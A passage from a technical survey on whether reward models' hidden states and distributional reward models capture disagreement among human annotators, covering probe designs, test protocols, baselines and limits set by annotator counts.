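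These figures come from an easy version of the task, which left out words on which the large model was only moderately unsure. Including them lowered accuracy from about 85% to 75% with the 65-billion-parameter model. The "aleatoric" label also covers words that the large model does not know. But comparing only cases with similar outputs would suit reward models well, because a probe that can distinguish contested from uncontested pairs with the same margin must be using something other than the margin.

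Hidden states do not always add so much. In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) predicted whether four models had answered multiple-choice questions correctly. The standard indicator is the probability that a model gives to its chosen answer. A regression on hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.650 to 0.829 for Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.809 to 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B. Across the four models, the gain was larger where the standard indicator was weaker. A reward model's margin is a very weak indicator of disagreement, so a probe could improve on it considerably. Still, these probes predicted factual errors, which a model may encode better than disagreement among annotators.

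Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, came closer to a conflict of values. They trained a separate linear probe for each of five ethical frameworks, including deontology, which judges acts by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences. For each scenario, they computed a conflict score,

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

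where p_d and p_u are the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes predict, and c_d and c_u measure how far each one lies from 50%. They then sampled ten answers to each scenario from the model. In three models, higher conflict scores went with more varied answers, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.36.

Varied answers show that the model is inconsistent, not that people disagree. The researchers acknowledge that hard scenarios could produce both conflicting probes and varied answers. They sampled scenarios only from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, which tends to inflate a correlation. In later checks, the probes' predictions often changed when the researchers reworded a scenario, so the predictions depended partly on the benchmark's phrasing.

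One result on annotator disagreement itself comes from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on frozen embeddings to predict how these judgments divide. The entropy of its predictions correlated at 0.284 with the entropy of the human labels. Kohli trained a whole language model on the same kind of labels and got 0.643. The two studies may differ in other ways, so freezing may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is a reason to expect only modest results from a probe.

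### Preference probes that did worse on a second look

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects its own earlier versions. Kirin probed Ouro, a language model that runs its layers four times for each token, to predict which of two replies people had preferred in HH-RLHF. The first version reported accuracies of 95.2% for a small neural network and 84.5% for a linear probe. The corrected figures are 64.7% and 61.5%.

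The network had learned to favour whichever reply came first, and Kirin's test always put the preferred reply first. Reversing the order cut the network's accuracy from 94.9% to 19.2%. The linear probe's score came from a leak between the training and test sets. Each pair supplied two rows of data, the difference between the hidden states and its negative, and Kirin's random split often put one row in each set. The second version's figures were too low because Kirin had kept only the first 384 tokens of each conversation. The replies come at the end, so the two inputs were identical in about 8% of the test pairs.

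The leak would be even worse for disagreement, because both orders of a pair have the same disagreement label. For a probe that ignores order, the test set would contain exact copies of training examples. Truncation could also mislead, because if it makes the two inputs in a pair identical, the pair looks like one that nobody could disagree about.

A low score also needs careful interpretation. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, trained linear probes on several language models and got 57–62% on HH-RLHF. They note that annotators agree with each other about 63% of the time on this dataset and conclude that the probes are close to the ceiling. But the ceiling may be higher. If annotators split in the same proportion on every pair, 63% agreement would mean about 75.5% of them prefer the more popular response.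 A probe that always picked that response would then match a random annotator 75.5% of the time. The ceiling would be 63% only if annotators were either unanimous or evenly split on every pair.

*JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of 95 evaluation settings, shows a similar pattern. Probes on the language model Qwen3-32B averaged 78.1%, against 70.1% for the best reward model or language-model judge, but no method exceeded about 57% on two datasets where annotators disagreed. A disagreement probe might still work on the same data. When annotators split evenly over a pair, no method can predict an individual vote much better than chance, but the split itself may be easy to predict.

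### The test, step by step

A direct test would go as follows:

1. Choose a scalar reward model whose training data do not include the test pairs, and freeze all its weights.
2. Take pairs that several people have judged, and label each one as contested, an agreed preference or an agreed tie.
3. Run both responses through the model, keeping the end of each text, and record the last token's hidden state at several layers.
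4. Combine the two hidden states into features that do not depend on the order of the responses.
5. Divide the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both training and test sets, and keep at least one source of prompts out of training entirely.
6. Fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, and choose the layer and the penalty on separate validation data.
7. Report the AUROC for contested pairs against agreed preferences, and separately against agreed ties.

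The test needs a frozen reward model because training the model to predict disagreement can add information about disagreement that its hidden states previously lacked. Fang and colleagues, for example, also train a reward model that predicts both a mean reward and a standard deviation, using separate heads on one Llama network. Accurate predictions from that model would show that disagreement can be predicted from the text, but not that an ordinary reward model encodes it.

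The test needs a reward model that was trained in full, not only at the head, because otherwise it can't show how reward training affects the hidden states. Full training can change them substantially. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) compares the two methods on reward models trained with 8,000 comparisons. Full training raised accuracy on familiar data from 62.2% to 66.1%, but lowered it on HHH Alignment, an unfamiliar benchmark, from 68.8% to 65.1%. The paper attributes the loss to distorted pretrained features and notes that larger training sets can offset it. The best models to probe for disagreement would be two fully trained ones that share a starting point, one trained on every vote and the other on majority labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues have already built such pairs.

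MultiPref and HelpSteer2 can supply the annotator votes. Jha rejected HelpSteer2 because it contained only aggregated scores, so researchers would need its later release with individual ratings. Fang and colleagues also extracted about 20,000 pairs with vote shares from HelpSteer3. A MultiPref test set of 2,000 pairs would contain about 800 contested ones, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.013 for an AUROC near 0.5, low enough to detect a small effect.

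Holding out prompts does not remove every shortcut. Six language models wrote MultiPref's responses, and if one model's responses divide annotators more than the others', a probe could do well by recognising that model's style. Researchers could check this by leaving one model's responses out of the probe's training data and testing the probe on them. They should also choose the layer separately for each reward model. In *JudgeBreak*, choosing a good layer improved accuracy by 8 points on average, but the best layer in one architecture was not the best in another.

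On an unfamiliar source, a prediction of 50% may mean that similar pairs are contested half the time or that the probe was trained on no similar pairs. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, designed a probe that estimates these two kinds of uncertainty separately. Applied to an image model, it gave, with high confidence, a 57% chance that an olive is a fruit, because people differ over this. It gave a 91% chance that an olive on a tree belonged to a made-up category, "blicket", but with low confidence. Wang and colleagues validated the method on images, so its performance on disagreement over text is unknown.

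### Why the difference between hidden states fails

Probes that predict preferences usually take the difference between the two responses' hidden states, z = h_A − h_B, as input. Suppose a linear probe for disagreement scores a pair as u · z + c. Swapping the responses changes the score to −u · z + c. This suits a preference probe, because the preference label flips too, but disagreement between annotators doesn't depend on the order of the responses. The probe can give both orders of every pair the same score only if u · z is always 0, and then every pair gets the score c.

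Training cannot get around this. Suppose the training set contains every pair in both orders, and let L(u) be the average logistic loss for any fixed c. Swapping all the pairs leaves the dataset unchanged, so L(u) = L(−u). The loss is also convex, which gives

L(0) ≤ ½L(u) + ½L(−u) = L(u).

No choice of u does better than u = 0, however much data the researchers collect, and the AUROC is 0.5.

A difference probe might still seem to work if each pair appears in only one order. Jha reports that MultiPref's votes favour response B over response A by 1.78 to 1, so a probe could exploit the order of responses in the published data. Putting the chosen response first would not solve this, because the order would then depend on the votes that the probe is supposed to predict, and a two–two split has no chosen response.

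Swapping the responses does not change the features below. Researchers pick the directions d_j and d_k in advance, for example by running PCA on the differences in the training set.

| Feature | What a linear probe could learn from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, h_A + h_B | Which prompts and kinds of response divide people | Does not show how the two responses differ |
| Absolute projections, abs(d_k · z) | That people split when responses differ a lot in some respect, such as length | Depends on choosing useful directions |
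| Products, (d_j · z)(d_k · z) | How several differences combine | Needs many weights |
| h of the higher-scoring response minus h of the other | Which kinds of advantage are controversial | Unstable when the scores are nearly equal |

The sum of a pair's verbosity levels is not enough. A pair with levels 3 and 1 has the same sum as a pair with levels 2 and 2, but people are more likely to disagree about length in the first pair.

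In the earlier example, some readers value a response at c + v and others at c − v, where c is correctness and v is verbosity. The two groups prefer different responses exactly when (Δv)² > (Δc)², where Δ is the difference between the two responses. A linear probe on the squares can learn this rule by giving (Δv)² a weight of 1 and (Δc)² a weight of −1. But a hidden state with 4,096 entries has about 8.4 million distinct pairwise products, including squares, far too many to fit with 10,000 response pairs. Reducing z to 50 directions first leaves 1,275 products.

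The probe could also be a small neural network. Kirin tested one that reads both replies together and scores them as ½[g(A, B) − g(B, A)], which changes sign when the replies are swapped. Changing the minus to a plus makes the score the same in either order, as a disagreement detector requires.

### What the probe has to beat

The obvious baseline is the margin between the two responses' reward scores, but testing it only with a rule that flags small margins could understate how well it predicts disagreement. In one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' models, contested pairs had wider margins on average than agreed ties and narrower margins than agreed preferences, so a rule that flags medium margins might do better. A fair baseline would fit a flexible curve to predict disagreement from both scores.

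It would also help to fit a new scalar head to all the individual votes, using the same frozen hidden states, and flag pairs with a small margin under that head. If this identifies disagreement as well as the disagreement probe does, the original head was using the wrong direction in the hidden states, and there is no need to suppose that the model has a separate signal for disagreement.

Another baseline should use only simple properties of the text, such as the length of each response, its format and the topic of the prompt. These may predict disagreement fairly well. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) predicted from the text alone how much ratings of offensive and toxic language would vary. Their predictions had a moderate positive correlation with the actual variance, though items on which people held opposing views were harder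 to predict. If a reward-model probe does no better than a text classifier, there is little reason to use the reward model's hidden states to predict disagreement.

Researchers should then train the same probe on the language model that the reward model started from. Galatolo and Beloucif found that preference training moved the average hidden states of chosen and rejected responses up to 40% further apart on standard preference datasets, but reduced or removed the separation on PRISM, whose annotators come from diverse backgrounds. Although they studied chatbots rather than reward models, reward training could likewise strengthen signals that match its labels and weaken others.

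Finally, a probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 because, as Xu and colleagues put it, accuracy alone cannot distinguish "genuine encoding from memorization". In a control task, researchers train the same probe on labels unrelated to the text, such as a random label for each prompt that all its pairs share. If the probe predicts these labels on the test set, some prompts there must have near-copies in the training set.

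A stricter control shuffles the real labels only among pairs with similar lengths and topics. This preserves any link between those properties and disagreement but removes other links. The probe's AUROC on the shuffled data then shows how well it can predict disagreement using only the length and topic information in the hidden state. Researchers could also reword some responses without changing their content, as Xu and colleagues did with their scenarios, and check that the predictions stay about the same.

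### How to read the results

| Result on new prompts | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The reward-model probe only matches the text baseline | It may be reading length, topic and similar cues |
| It beats the text baseline but only matches the original language model | The information came from earlier training and survived reward training |
| It beats the original model | Reward training added information about disagreement or made it easier to read |
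| It does worse than the original model | Reward training removed the information or made it harder to read |
| It works on familiar sources but fails on new ones | The probe learned patterns specific to the dataset |

If the reward model beats the original model, comparing the version trained on every vote with the version trained on majority labels would help explain why. If only the first beats the original, that would suggest it had learned from dissenting votes. If both do equally well, the likelier explanation is that reward training made relevant qualities, such as verbosity, easier to read from the hidden states.

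The choice of features also affects how to interpret a probe's success. If a probe works with the sum of the two responses' hidden states, each hidden state probably indicates how much that response, or its prompt, divides people. If only products work, the probe may be deriving disagreement from ordinary differences in quality.

Failure would be harder to interpret, because the information might be absent, a linear probe might be unable to read it, or the votes might be too noisy. Training a whole language model on the same labels would help narrow down the cause. If that works and the probe does not, the labels are good enough, and the problem is the frozen hidden states or the probe's simplicity. If neither works, the problem is probably the data.

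### How few annotators limit the score

With only four votes per pair, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC well below 1. Suppose people divide evenly on half of the pairs and nine to one on the rest. Four annotators will agree unanimously on 12.5% of the evenly divided pairs, which will then count as uncontested. They will split on 34% of the nine-to-one pairs, which will then count as contested. A detector that perfectly separated the two kinds of pairs would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.78. With two annotators per pair, it would be 0.68. With 20 annotators, and a rule that at least six must dissent for a pair to count as contested, it would be 0.97.

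A probe that scores 0.65 on MultiPref might therefore be better than it looks. Comparisons with the baselines are still fair, because the same noisy labels limit both the probe and the baselines. In HelpSteer2, the number of annotators also varies from three to five per pair, which affects how often they split. If three-quarters of people prefer one response, three annotators will split 56% of the time and five will split 76%. Researchers should compare pairs with the same number of annotators, or a probe could do well by learning which kinds of prompts got more annotators.

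Studies of other tasks suggest how many votes would be enough. Kohli trained models on random subsets of ChaosNLI's 100 judgments per item. About ten judgments per item gave most of the improvement in matching the overall distribution of labels, but ranking items by how much people disagreed took 20 to 50. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied polarisation in ratings of toxic and hateful language and found that reliable estimates need no more than about 20 annotators per comment. Both papers note that many datasets have only three to five annotators per item.

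Only the test pairs would need many judgments each. Researchers could train the probe on MultiPref as it is and collect 20 judgments for each of 500 test pairs. That would take 10,000 new judgments, about a quarter of the number already in MultiPref.

To learn whether a split reflects lasting differences between people, researchers would have to ask the same annotators twice. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, derive an exact measure of those differences from repeated judgments. Let D_diff be the chance that two different annotators disagree about a pair, and D_same the chance that one annotator gives different answers on two occasions. Then

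D_diff − D_same = τ/2,

where τ measures how much annotators differ in their average answers, counting a vote for one response as 1 and a vote for the other as −1. If half of people always choose A and half always choose B, the gap is 0.5. If everyone chooses at random, it is 0. The result assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent apart from that person's stable tastes, so there should be enough time between them for people to forget what they said.

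Measuring τ accurately for a single pair takes many repeated judgments, but the gap can be averaged over many pairs. Researchers could take a few hundred pairs that the probe flags as contested and a few hundred that it does not, and ask the same people to judge each pair twice. A wider gap among the flagged pairs would show that the probe detects lasting differences of opinion. If the gap is no wider but people contradict themselves more often on the flagged pairs, the probe mostly detects pairs on which individuals have no settled view.

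## Reward models trained to output a distribution

Several research groups have trained reward models to predict disagreement, instead of looking for it inside a model that outputs one score. A distributional reward model gives each response a range of possible scores, which should be wide when some readers would like the response and others would not. These models show whether disagreement is predictable from the text of a prompt and its responses, which it must be for a probe on a scalar reward model to succeed.

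### Learning a spread from votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning, and they built it in two versions. The mean-and-variance version has two outputs, which describe the reward of a response a as a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). To predict a vote, one draws a reward for each response and sees which is higher. The chance that a wins is

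P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. When an annotator prefers a, the loss is −log of this probability.

The categorical version has ten outputs, which spread a response's probability over ten evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1. If p_i(a) is the probability that a has the i-th reward, then

P(a preferred to b) = Σ_i Σ_j p_i(a) p_j(b) c_ij,

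where c_ij is 1 if i > j, ½ if i = j and 0 otherwise. The loss is again −log of the probability of the observed vote. This version can put half the probability at the bottom of the scale and half at the top, whereas a normal distribution has only one peak.

The training data contain no label for how much people disagree about a response, so the model has to infer this from how the response fares against others. In the researchers' synthetic data, for example, responses are numbers between 0 and 1, and people disagree only about those above 0.8. A response at 0.4 always beats one at 0.1 and always loses to one at 0.7, while a response at 0.9 gets half the votes against either the 0.1 or the 0.7 response.

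An ordinary reward model gives the responses at 0.4 and 0.9 the same score, but a distributional model can fit both responses' comparison records by giving the first a narrow distribution and the second a wide one. Siththaranjan and colleagues' models did learn wide distributions above 0.8. But this test compares every response with many others, while real annotators compare only a few responses to each prompt.

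The researchers then turned to HH-RLHF, with its mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. With the original labels, the mixture was hardly hidden at all. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke a harmful reply, and most in the helpfulness part were ordinary requests, so a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. To hide it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the comparisons by the opposite criterion. (When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time.)

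They measured the effect of hidden context with a version of explained variance,

r² = Var(μ) / (Var(μ) + E[σ²]).

The numerator is how much the mean reward varies between responses, and E[σ²] is the average variance within a response. If hidden context has no effect, r² is 1.

| Training labels | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
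| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions have their lowest r² on the combined labels, so the measure detects the conflict. But its absolute values mean little, because on the same helpfulness labels it attributes 11% of the variance to hidden context in one version and 37% in the other. Part of this gap may come from a term that rewards spread-out distributions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues added to the categorical loss to stabilise training.

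The conflict in this test was also partly artificial, and r² describes a whole dataset, not individual responses. The paper illustrates individual responses with a refusal and a compliant answer to a question about which tools would cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gives the compliant answer both a higher mean and a higher variance, as one would expect if helpfulness and harmlessness labels favor opposite answers.

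### The scale that votes leave open

The mean-and-variance model has a flaw: votes cannot determine the scale of its means and standard deviations, no matter how many are collected. Suppose two responses have means of 1 and 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The model predicts that 76% of people prefer the first. If the means are 10 and 0 and both standard deviations are 10, the prediction is still 76%. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same positive constant leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. Adding the same constant to every mean also leaves them unchanged, as it does in ordinary reward models.

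A single constant for the whole dataset would do little harm. Responses would keep the same ranking by standard deviation, and r² would not change, because its numerator and denominator would grow by the same factor.

But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the constant can be different for every prompt. Doubling the means and standard deviations for the necklace answers, without changing those for any other prompt, would leave the predicted votes exactly the same. So votes alone do not determine whether people differ more over the necklace answers than over two explanations of Schrödinger's cat.

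The problem is worst when each prompt has only two responses. A model that sets every standard deviation to 1 can match any non-unanimous vote exactly by adjusting the means, so the data don't require one response to have a wider distribution than another. Anything the network learns about spread must come from its tendency to treat similar texts alike. For instance, if long answers to many prompts get mixed votes regardless of quality, the simplest way to fit the votes may be to give long answers a wide distribution.

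The categorical version has a related problem. Its loss depends only on which of two rewards is higher, so changing the spacing between the ten values can change the variance of the distribution without changing any predicted vote.

### Adding ties and strength of preference

Zhang and colleagues changed the mean-and-variance model so that it learns from more than who won. Their model still predicts a mean and a variance for each response. The difference in reward between responses A and B then determines an annotator's label:

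| Difference, r_A − r_B | Label |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | A firmly preferred |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A slightly preferred |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Tie |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | B slightly preferred |
| −1.5 or less | B firmly preferred |

Two pairs can have differences that both average 0 but vary by different amounts. If the standard deviation is 0.4, 79% of annotators should call a tie and almost nobody should have a firm preference. If it is 3, only 13% should call a tie, while 31% should firmly prefer A and 31% should firmly prefer B. A Bradley-Terry model gives both pairs a margin of 0, but the labels here distinguish indifference from disagreement between annotators.

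The cut-offs also fix the scale of the rewards. If all the rewards doubled, some predicted ties would become slight preferences and the predictions would no longer match the labels. For a single pair, the labels determine the mean and spread of the difference in reward, but not how much of that spread comes from each response.

Another change accounts for the same person judging both responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method draws the two rewards independently, as if different people had judged each response. In their synthetic data, half the people value both the response at 0.9 and the one at 0.85, and the rest value neither. Counting a tie as half a win, the response at 0.9 should win 75% of the time, but independent draws from the correct distributions give only 62.5%.

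Zhang and colleagues therefore let the two rewards be correlated, with correlation ρ. The variance of the difference becomes

σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B.

If the rewards for two answers each have a standard deviation of 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 when their correlation ρ is 0, but only 0.63 when ρ is 0.8. During training, ρ is the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant. That share is unknown for a new pair, so the finished detector ignores ρ. It might therefore flag disagreement over two near-identical answers on a divisive subject, even if every annotator would call them a tie.

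Finally, they trained the model to predict the distribution of all the annotators' labels. If two annotators firmly prefer the long necklace answer, one slightly prefers it and one firmly prefers the short answer, the target is 50%, 25%, 0%, 0% and 25% across the five labels. The loss is the KL divergence between these shares and the predicted ones.

For HelpSteer2, Zhang and colleagues also trained a five-way classifier, again with a KL loss, to predict what share of annotators will give each rating from 1 to 5. The model can learn the spread of ratings directly because several people rate each response on a fixed scale.

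### How well these models find contested pairs

To flag contested pairs with the mean-and-variance models, the researchers compute

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

and look for low values, which arise when the means are close or the distributions wide. They chose λ on 500 development pairs. With the classifier, they multiply the predicted probability of a rating of 1 by that of a 5. The product is highest, at 0.25, when the classifier predicts that half of annotators will give each.

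Accuracy in the table is how often a model's preferred response matches an individual annotator's choice. AUROC measures how well contested pairs are detected among the 500 test pairs from each dataset.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
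| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' loss | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five-way classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance model predicts preferences as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model and detects disagreement better. The classifier detects disagreement best but is about two points less accurate.

The original loss gives poor accuracy here, which may be due to how the model was trained. The loss didn't have this problem in Siththaranjan and colleagues' own experiments, where their mean-and-variance model identified the more helpful response 68.4% of the time, compared with 68.2% for an ordinary reward model.

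These detectors are weak. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC 0.16 higher than that of standard reward models, but the standard models score below chance. If the rule were reversed to flag large margins instead of small ones, the Bradley-Terry model would score 0.542 on MultiPref, and Nemotron would score 0.600, close to the distributional model's 0.615. A fair comparison would use the development pairs to set the direction of the rule for both kinds of model.

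The test sets are also small. If only firmly contested pairs count as contested, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so 0.615 and 0.648 are clearly above chance and 0.582 is about two standard errors above it. The gap between 0.573 and 0.582 is too small to show that either loss is better on HelpSteer2.

A detector with an AUROC of 0.615 would be of limited use to a developer. Suppose 11% of pairs are firmly contested, and the detector's values for those pairs and for the rest follow separate normal curves of equal width. If the developer flagged a fifth of all pairs, about 17% of the flagged pairs would be contested, and the detector would miss two-thirds of the contested pairs.

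Zhang and colleagues also applied the classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. For each prompt, they averaged the classifier's divisiveness measure over responses from five strong language models, then read the 50 prompts with the highest averages. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in another 8 the task was underspecified.

The detector evidently finds recognisable kinds of disagreement, but not a representative sample of them. Of the contested HelpSteer2 pairs that the researchers had sorted by hand, only 4% were disputes over whether to comply, while 44% involved verbosity. The detector may mostly recognise requests that some people would find objectionable, which a simple classifier of prompt topics might also do.

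Two responses can also be divisive without forming a contested pair. If one annotator rates them 5 and 4, and a harsher one rates them 2 and 1, each response's ratings differ by three points, yet both annotators prefer the first. A detector based on the spread of ratings would wrongly flag this pair as contested.

Even so, the results show that the text contains some information about whether annotators will disagree. They are weaker evidence about ordinary reward models, because both groups trained the underlying language model along with the new outputs, and this training can add information about disagreement to the model.

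### Two quality thresholds

Fang and colleagues fix the scale in a different way, by asking about each response separately. They add two thresholds, τ₁ < τ₂, and a label for whether the response's quality exceeds each one. This amounts to sorting responses into bad, middling and good. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the lower and upper thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Then the standard deviation s and mean r of the reward are

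s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, set the thresholds at −1 and 1. Suppose 80% of readers place the long necklace answer above the lower threshold and 40% place it above the upper one. Then z₁ = 0.84 and z₂ = −0.25, which gives

s = 2 / 1.09 ≈ 1.83 and r = −1 + 1.83 × 0.84 ≈ 0.54.

An answer with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 would clear the lower threshold for nearly everyone and the upper one for about 18%. Two answers with the same average appeal therefore produce different labels if one divides readers more. One threshold would not be enough, because a single probability cannot determine both the mean and the standard deviation.

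The researchers tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true means and standard deviations. The model with thresholds estimated both more accurately than a model trained only on votes, even when up to 40% of the threshold labels were corrupted.

The real data had no such labels from annotators, so they made them by scoring every response with Skywork, a public reward model, or with one of two DeepSeek language models acting as judges. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each response got only one score, so the labels record no disagreement between readers. If the network can't reliably predict a response's category, the loss can push it towards a large standard deviation, whether or not people would disagree about the response.

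The training loss still includes the human annotators' vote shares, with ten times the weight of the threshold labels. But Fang and colleagues drop every pair whose votes split evenly, which removes some of the most contested pairs in the data.

Their main results concern accuracy. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MultiPref, adding Skywork's threshold labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 78.3% to 82.9%. On PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 61.3%. Skywork scores 93.1% and 66.5% on the two benchmarks, so the improvement may come from learning a stronger model's judgments of quality, and it does not show that the model learned more about disagreement.

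The thresholds also weakened the otherwise strong correlation between the predicted means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model now separates quality from uncertainty. It may, but a standard deviation can be unrelated to quality and still predict disagreement poorly. Comparing the standard deviations with annotators' actual splits, as Zhang and colleagues did, would show whether they reflect disagreement.

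### Several peaks from a frozen reward model

If half of readers rate a response 0 out of 4 and half rate it 4, a normal distribution describes their ratings poorly, because its single peak would be at 2, a rating nobody gave. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid assuming any shape for the distribution by using diffusion, the method behind many image generators.

They start with FsfairX, a scalar reward model built on Llama-3, remove its scalar head and freeze the rest. For each prompt and response they compute the last token's hidden state h. They then train a small network of about 12 million parameters to generate rewards from h. In training, they take a real rating r₀ and mix it with random noise ε:

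r_t = √ᾱ_t · r₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε,

where ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the step number t rises, so that later steps contain more noise. The network receives r_t, t and h, and learns to predict ε. To score a new response, the researchers start from pure noise and remove the predicted noise over ten steps. They do this 32 times from different random starts. If similar responses in the training data received ratings of 0 and 4, some runs should end near 0 and others near 4.

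This design comes closer to a direct test on a scalar reward model than the other distributional models do, because training cannot change h. Any information about disagreement in the output must already be in FsfairX's hidden states. However, the new network is much larger than a linear probe, and Wang and colleagues did not train it to predict annotator splits. Its main training set has 569,000 examples, with ratings on up to 19 qualities such as helpfulness and coherence.

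Each example gives one value per rated quality, so the network learns a spread only when responses with similar hidden states have different ratings. The ratings could differ because readers disagree, or because the responses differ in quality in a way that h fails to capture, as when one of two similar-looking answers contains an error.

Wang and colleagues compared the output with human opinion using the individual ratings in HelpSteer2, which are on a scale from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings of the same response differed by at least two points in 43.5% of cases and formed separated clusters in 28.2%. The researchers regard such clusters as evidence of structured disagreement.

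With three to five ratings per response, clusters can easily appear by chance. Suppose 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% of annotators give ratings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a distribution without two camps. The ratings of three randomly chosen annotators would skip a value between the lowest and highest about 41% of the time. If "separated" means a gap of this kind, we can't conclude from the 28.2% figure that readers fall into distinct groups.

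The next table shows how far the model's distributions were from the human ones, so lower is better. Wasserstein distance is the average number of rating points that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The Jensen–Shannon and L1 distances compare the probability of each rating without accounting for how far apart the ratings are. The "overall distribution" baseline predicts the same mix of ratings for every response.

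| Quality | Prediction | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Diffusion model | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall distribution | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | Single point | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | Diffusion model | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall distribution | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness | Single point | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

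The diffusion model is closest on all three measures for helpfulness. For correctness, it is closest only on Wasserstein distance, and a baseline that predicts the same mix of ratings for every response does better on the other two. A lower Wasserstein distance doesn't necessarily mean the model predicts disagreement. A model can reduce the distance by predicting how good each response is, which puts its distribution in roughly the right place even if the width and shape are wrong. A more informative baseline would keep the diffusion model's mean for each response but give every response the same spread.

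The number of peaks is more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues counted an output as having several peaks if its samples fell in separated parts of the rating scale.

| Human ratings of the response | Several peaks, helpfulness | Several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by one point at most | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Differ by two points or more | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

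More peaks go with more disagreement. The researchers do not report an AUROC, but a detector that flags outputs with several peaks would have one of ½(1 + 0.555 − 0.376), or about 0.59, for separating helpfulness ratings that differ by two points or more from those that differ by less. For separating responses with both low and high ratings from those with close agreement, it would be 0.63. Zhang and colleagues' figures are similar, but they are for detecting contested pairs rather than divisive responses.

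Part of the association may come from average quality. If a response averages 3.9 out of 4, its ratings have almost no room to differ, and a model that scores it accurately should produce a single peak near the top. Mediocre responses leave more room for both human disagreement and several peaks. Ruling this out would require comparing responses with the same average rating.

The peaks may also depend on how Wang and colleagues generate the samples. They use a technique called guidance, which exaggerates the influence of h by a chosen factor. A factor of 1 would sample from the distribution the network learned, but their default is 7, which gave the best accuracy on RewardBench 2. That accuracy fell from 65.6% to 51.3% when they removed the noise in 50 steps instead of 10, although more steps normally follow the learned distribution more closely. The samples therefore don't directly show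 what the network learned about human ratings.

The new head also predicts preferences slightly better than the one it replaced, averaging 66.2 over six benchmark scores, against 64.3 for FsfairX with its original scalar head. Both heads use the same hidden states, so this result, like the experiments with PCA heads, suggests that the scalar head left some useful information unused. However, the extra training data may explain the gain, which concerns overall quality rather than disagreement.

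Wang and colleagues' results are the best sign so far that a scalar reward model's hidden states contain information related to disagreement. The results do not show whether reward training added this information, because the researchers report no comparison with the original Llama-3 model or with a simple text classifier.

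## What the spread of an ensemble measures

Developers often estimate how uncertain a reward is by training several reward models, called an ensemble, and comparing their scores. If three models score a response at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, their average looks more reliable than if they score it at −3, 2 and 7.

In most ensembles, all the members are trained to estimate the same scores from the same votes, so their spread mainly reflects how much the training data leave those scores undetermined. A wide spread therefore does not mean that people would disagree as well.

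### Ways to build an ensemble

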